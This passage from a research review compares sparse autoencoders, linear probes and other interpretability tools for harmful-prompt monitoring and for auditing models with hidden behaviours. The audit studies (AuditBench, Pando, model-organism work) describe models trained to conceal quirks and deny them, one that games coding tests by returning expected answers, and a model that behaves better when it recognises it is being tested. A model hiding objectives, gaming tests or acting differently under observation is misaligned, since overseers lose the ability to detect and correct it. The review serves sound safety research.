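Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise users asking for help with something harmful, including users who disguised the request with a jailbreak. They then tested the probes on different datasets, which included new jailbreaks and harmless requests involving harmful-looking text, such as repeating a passage in capital letters.

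The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. The best single latent did worse even on the training data. Probes with around 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, to separate information lost by the SAE from problems with choosing latents. The probe's performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts. Average fidelity over ordinary text would probably not reveal this loss.

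A difference of that size could matter in a deployed monitor. An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, 0.1% of harmless prompts look more suspicious than a given harmful one. Among 10,000 prompts of which one is harmful, about ten harmless prompts would outrank the harmful one at that AUC, compared with about 490 at an AUC of 0.951. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute, but neither their test nor the 113 tasks measured false alarms on real traffic.

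The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. It worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that an SAE had helped them make.

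### Did a better frontier help?

The 90-SAE study doesn't answer this question, because Wang and colleagues measured loss recovered for their SAEs but compared only autointerp with steering. In a limited test of sparsity, Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with high and low L0s steered about equally well. This finding is compatible with the 90-SAE study, although they present it as a contrast. Autointerp can predict steering better among sparse SAEs even if sparse SAEs do not steer better overall.

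The evidence on detection is more direct. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on Gemma-2-2B SAEs of eight designs, taken from *SAEBench*. Probes on newer designs performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not seem to have improved probing in difficult conditions.

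Release date is only a rough substitute for position on the frontier, though. Matryoshka SAEs were the newest of the eight designs but had one of the weaker frontiers at low L0. Plotting probing performance directly against fidelity at each L0 would be a better test. A real relationship might also be hard to detect with only eight designs.

SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width made little difference, so the researchers used the densest available SAEs for most of their tests. The standard plot separates designs most clearly below an L0 of 100, but SAEs in that range are a poor choice for detection.

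Kantamneni and Engels would like SAEs to be trained for useful tasks, even if this makes the frontier slightly worse. Smith and colleagues advise researchers to "focus much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" and more on the faults that limit SAEs in practice. To address one such fault, they penalised latents that fire on a large share of tokens. Reconstruction became slightly worse at a given L0, but most of these latents disappeared, and understandability, weighted by how often each latent fired, stayed the same or improved.

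### What a probe cannot offer

The standard plot can't include a linear probe, because a probe doesn't reconstruct anything. An SAE design can therefore score best on the plot and still perform worse than a method the plot leaves out. For a user who only needs to detect harmful intent, a probe can dominate every SAE on accuracy and cost.

The SAE is no longer dominated if the comparison also counts the ability to browse a dictionary of concepts that nobody specified. As with any added measure, this one matters only if browsing the dictionary leads to something useful.

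Supervised methods can also produce dictionaries. Wu and colleagues released ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions for about 16,000 concepts, which users can search much like an SAE's latents. These dictionaries could replace an SAE for detection and steering, but someone has to supply the list of concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from descriptions of an SAE's latents.

### The case for discovery

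In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains most of the conflicting results. In detection and steering, the user names a concept and the method detects or steers it. Prompts, probes and finetuning are all good at this. In discovery, the user starts with a question, such as which qualities make people click on a headline, and the method must find the concepts that answer it.

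One method trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects latents that predict an outcome, and turns the latents' descriptions into hypotheses. On data such as news headlines and speeches in Congress, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. In a study of how a language model writes rhymes, researchers found that after the model wrote a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, and "rabbit" was the word that would end the next line. They confirmed through further interventions that the model had planned the rhyme.

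Less reliable latents can also be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent for protest fires on only 60% of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor detector, but a researcher could still use it to form the hypothesis that such headlines attract more clicks. The researcher could then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. Peng and colleagues point out that this check exposes false hypotheses before they do harm.

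The check can't catch a concept that the SAE misses. If a concept has no latent, or other latents have absorbed most of its occurrences, the researcher has no hypothesis to test. False leads waste time, but the researcher has no sign that a concept was missed. This is a serious limit for safety work because the missed concept might be the dangerous one.

Simpler methods can sometimes make the same discoveries as SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found one SAE latent that exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and another showing that AI-written texts in a second dataset ended in a full stop more often than human ones. They later used logistic regression to find both problems, by looking at the examples where its predictions differed from the labels or where it responded most strongly. Kantamneni and Engels still thought the SAE made the work much easier, and doubted that logistic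 regression would find an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important.

The evidence for discovery also mostly concerns facts about data, such as why people click on headlines, rather than what a model is hiding. Even the question marks in the DeepMind study were a feature of the prompts. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers may consider known concepts more important, and they do not rule out SAEs for detection and steering. They do explain why poor results on those tasks need not settle the value of SAEs. To measure discovery itself, experimenters need a case where they know the answer and the investigators do not, as in an auditing game.

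## Do these measures predict help in auditing a model for hidden behaviour?

No published study of language models appears to have tested whether SAEs with a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity are more useful in an audit. The closest studies compare SAEs with other tools and mostly find that SAEs add little to what an investigator can learn by talking to the model. The results depend heavily on how researchers created the hidden behaviour and how well the investigator uses the tools.

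### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a behaviour and hide it, and investigators try to discover what it is. The researchers know the answer, so they can score a tool by its uplift, which is how much it raises the investigators' success rate. In one early game with human teams, the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even where those scores were mistaken. Three of the four teams found the objective, and SAEs were among their tools.

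Uplift measures usefulness more directly than sparsity or fidelity does, since an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly without helping anyone notice a hidden objective. The game also scores SAEs on the same scale as methods that the standard plot leaves out, such as prompting. Because the investigators cannot name the concept in advance, the game tests discovery, where the case for SAEs seemed strongest.

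Human games are hard to repeat, since investigators who have learned the answer can't play again. Recent studies use AI agents as investigators instead.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

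The researchers used two methods to train each behaviour into models. Transcript distillation uses example chats that show the behaviour, while synthetic document finetuning uses invented documents that describe it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again with two methods. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate transcripts without the admissions, and KTO also penalises the original admissions. Applying all four combinations of methods to each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

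The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the behaviour correctly. Each tool's average is taken over 896 runs, with 16 runs per target.

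| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer for it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message, and in text completion it continues raw text outside the chat format. The scaffolded versions have another language model write up to 100 varied prompts at once and return all the results.

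The SAE tool listed the latents most active on 50 general prompts, after filtering out those that looked like noise. It gave little benefit on any type of target. The logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, also gave little benefit on any type. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better, beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

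### How training changed the results

The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT, but only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. On the second group, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The five tools that read or change activations raised success on the easiest group from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the models trained with KTO. These differences are not much larger than the noise. Each group has 14 models and 224 chat-only runs, so its average has a standard error of up to about 3 points from rerunning the investigator. A new set of 14 behaviours could shift the average further.

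Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of about 31% on transcript-trained models. This is probably because models trained on documents about their behaviour sometimes reproduce those documents when they continue raw text. A model that developed a bad objective by itself would have no such documents to reproduce, so the highest scores in the benchmark may be the least relevant to real audits.

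The best result for SAEs was on a document-trained model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE added. The SAE helped because latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling. This model was also one of the 12 the researchers used to develop their tools, including the filter on SAE latents, so the result may be better than it would be on a new model.

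No tool was best for every behaviour. Petri lowered the overall success rate, but the agent found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a behaviour involving animal welfare, Petri reduced successes from 60 to 37. If success on each behaviour is a separate measure, neither Petri nor chat alone dominates the other.

### From evidence to the right guess

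Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested each tool outside the full investigation. In one test, a language model that already knew the hidden behaviour judged whether the tool's output pointed towards it. A tool can pass this test and still provide no uplift, since recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer.

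The gap exists partly because agents don't use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. Scaffolding helped by generating many varied inputs in a single call.

Another cause is misleading output. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. This lowered success by 11 points on the easiest group of models.

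Agents also failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE provided a strong clue, latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better SAE might not have helped, because this one had already surfaced the relevant latents.

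### Evidence that the model does not give away

A tool may seem to reveal a model's inner workings when simply asking the model would have produced the same information. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate what a tool reveals about a model's inner workings from what the model would say if asked. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of these. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

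An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy in percent.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

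Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful and was harmful when they were not. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each input matters to the decision, helped in all three cases, while SAE latents helped in none. When the researchers used the SAE scores directly to identify which inputs belonged to the hidden rule, they did no better than chance.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on any tool's uplift. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If the agent makes the best possible use of everything it has, the tool can raise its accuracy by at most

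$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision once the agent knows everything else. A perfectly accurate tool therefore has no uplift if it repeats what the agent already knows. Real agents don't make the best possible use of evidence, so a tool can also help them by making known information easier to notice.

The SAEs in this study and in AuditBench came from existing collections for the original models, so they may have had no latents for behaviours that later training added. The poor results are therefore evidence against using ready-made SAEs for this task, but SAEs trained on the altered models might do better.

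### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied ordinary models instead of planting behaviours. They ran the models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited each prompt in several ways and measured whether the behaviour changed.

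For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

The researchers turned these experiments into a prediction test. A predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Some predictors could also use up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The table gives AUC scores on 1,294 predictions about Gemma-3-27B.

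| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With a natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's score much worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls did not help, nor did having another AI model tune the prompts and settings overnight.

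The tools' outputs usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 3 of 479 cases. Its output also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect, and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour.

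In one case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user had not named a channel. It had copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, and Opus guessed the cause more accurately without the descriptions.

The test excludes steering and other interventions, because changing the model's activations would come close to running the experiment whose result is to be predicted. The negative result therefore applies to tools that only read activations. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

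### Suggesting a cause or checking one

The prediction test also supplies the possible cause, whereas the main argument for SAEs is that they suggest causes nobody had considered. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues respond that language models are already good at suggesting causes. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had apparently revealed why a model behaved oddly, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. For each case, both models named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

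This weakens the case for using these tools to explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It is weaker evidence about finding behaviours that nobody has noticed, which is the harder part of many audits. One of the four cases was planning ahead in rhymed poetry, which earlier research had also described, so the models may have learned about it in training.

### Artificial test models

A behaviour that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that develops naturally. If a model is hiding a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This doesn't work when the cause of a behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt, as it was with the function's parameter names. This may explain why the same kinds of tools did well in some auditing games but didn't improve results on natural behaviour.

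*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) measured how much the training method affects whether hidden behaviour is found. The researchers gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that every model with a given quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model that had it. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's normal training instead of adding them afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

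Training a behaviour into a model artificially can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that adding a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities. Among 19 models with planted quirks, the logit lens worked better on those that kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The researchers therefore propose judging test models on several objectives: how reliably they show the behaviour, how much ability they keep, and how natural their outputs and activations are. Averaging a trained model's weights with those of the original produces a frontier of compromises between these objectives.

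### Investigators, false alarms and cost

An uplift score depends on the investigator as well as the tool. The SAE lowered Gemini's score in the prediction test by 0.047 and Opus's by only 0.002. Sheshadri and colleagues found that scaffolding mattered as much as the underlying tool, but say this may change as agents become more capable. Better agents may also need less help, which would leave less room for uplift.

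AuditBench does not penalise false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses for each right one. In practice, false alarms could make an audit unusable. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden behaviour, and an audit catches 58% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 58 correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about 6% of the flagged models would have a hidden behaviour.

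Cost should be measured separately. Testing one tool on all of AuditBench requires the investigator to write up to 22 million tokens, not counting the tool's output. In the prediction study, finding and checking the cause of one behaviour by editing prompts cost about $2. Anyone who can run that experiment has little reason to predict its result with an SAE, so the tools would be most valuable where no clean experiment exists, such as when deciding whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so.

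### The missing comparison with the frontier

These studies can't show whether a better frontier leads to better audits, because they did not compare SAEs at different positions on it. AuditBench, for example, used one existing set of SAEs at one layer of Llama. The closest test is on image generators. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found no positive association between explained variance and success at restoring supposedly erased concepts, but they warned against generalising.

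A direct test would give the same investigator several SAEs of different designs and L0s for the same target models. With 20 SAEs and AuditBench's usual number of runs, this would take 17,920 audits. It might still find nothing, because if every SAE has almost no uplift, success rates will hardly differ and the frontier will have little to predict. A smaller experiment could start with the few behaviours that SAEs are known to help reveal.

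### Should tasks decide what counts as progress?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and judging them by the sparsity-fidelity frontier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues call this a tactical error. They could see reconstruction error falling, but not how low it needed to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. They now recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and using whatever method works best on it.

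Their main example comes from an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers used a steering vector to suppress this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the simple vector at this task, and researchers could not have learned this from the SAEs' position on a frontier.

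Critics worry that judging research by tasks will push out work that leads to deeper understanding. One commenter on the essay says that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only projects with clear uses within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly objects that once a field measures progress by task performance, understanding no longer counts as progress. It argues that natural-language autoencoders fail both as a way to understand models and as practical tools, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may include reasoning that never took place in the model.

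Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and think some researchers should pursue it. But they argue that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and that it still needs some testing against evidence. A proxy task can test understanding, as an auditing game does, or be as simple as a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong.

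This is a good answer to the claim that tasks and understanding are opposed, but researchers could still optimise for the wrong task. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the pragmatic approach, warns that a proxy becomes a worse measure of the real goal as researchers optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but fail to catch a more careful deceiver.

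Scaffolded text completion may be an example of this in AuditBench. If the benchmark had included only document-trained models, the problem would have looked nearly solved, and researchers might have spent years refining a way to recover training documents. Testing on transcript-trained models exposed the method's weakness, which supports using proxy tasks as long as they vary in the ways that real cases might. But researchers need some understanding of how models come to hide things to choose which variations to include.
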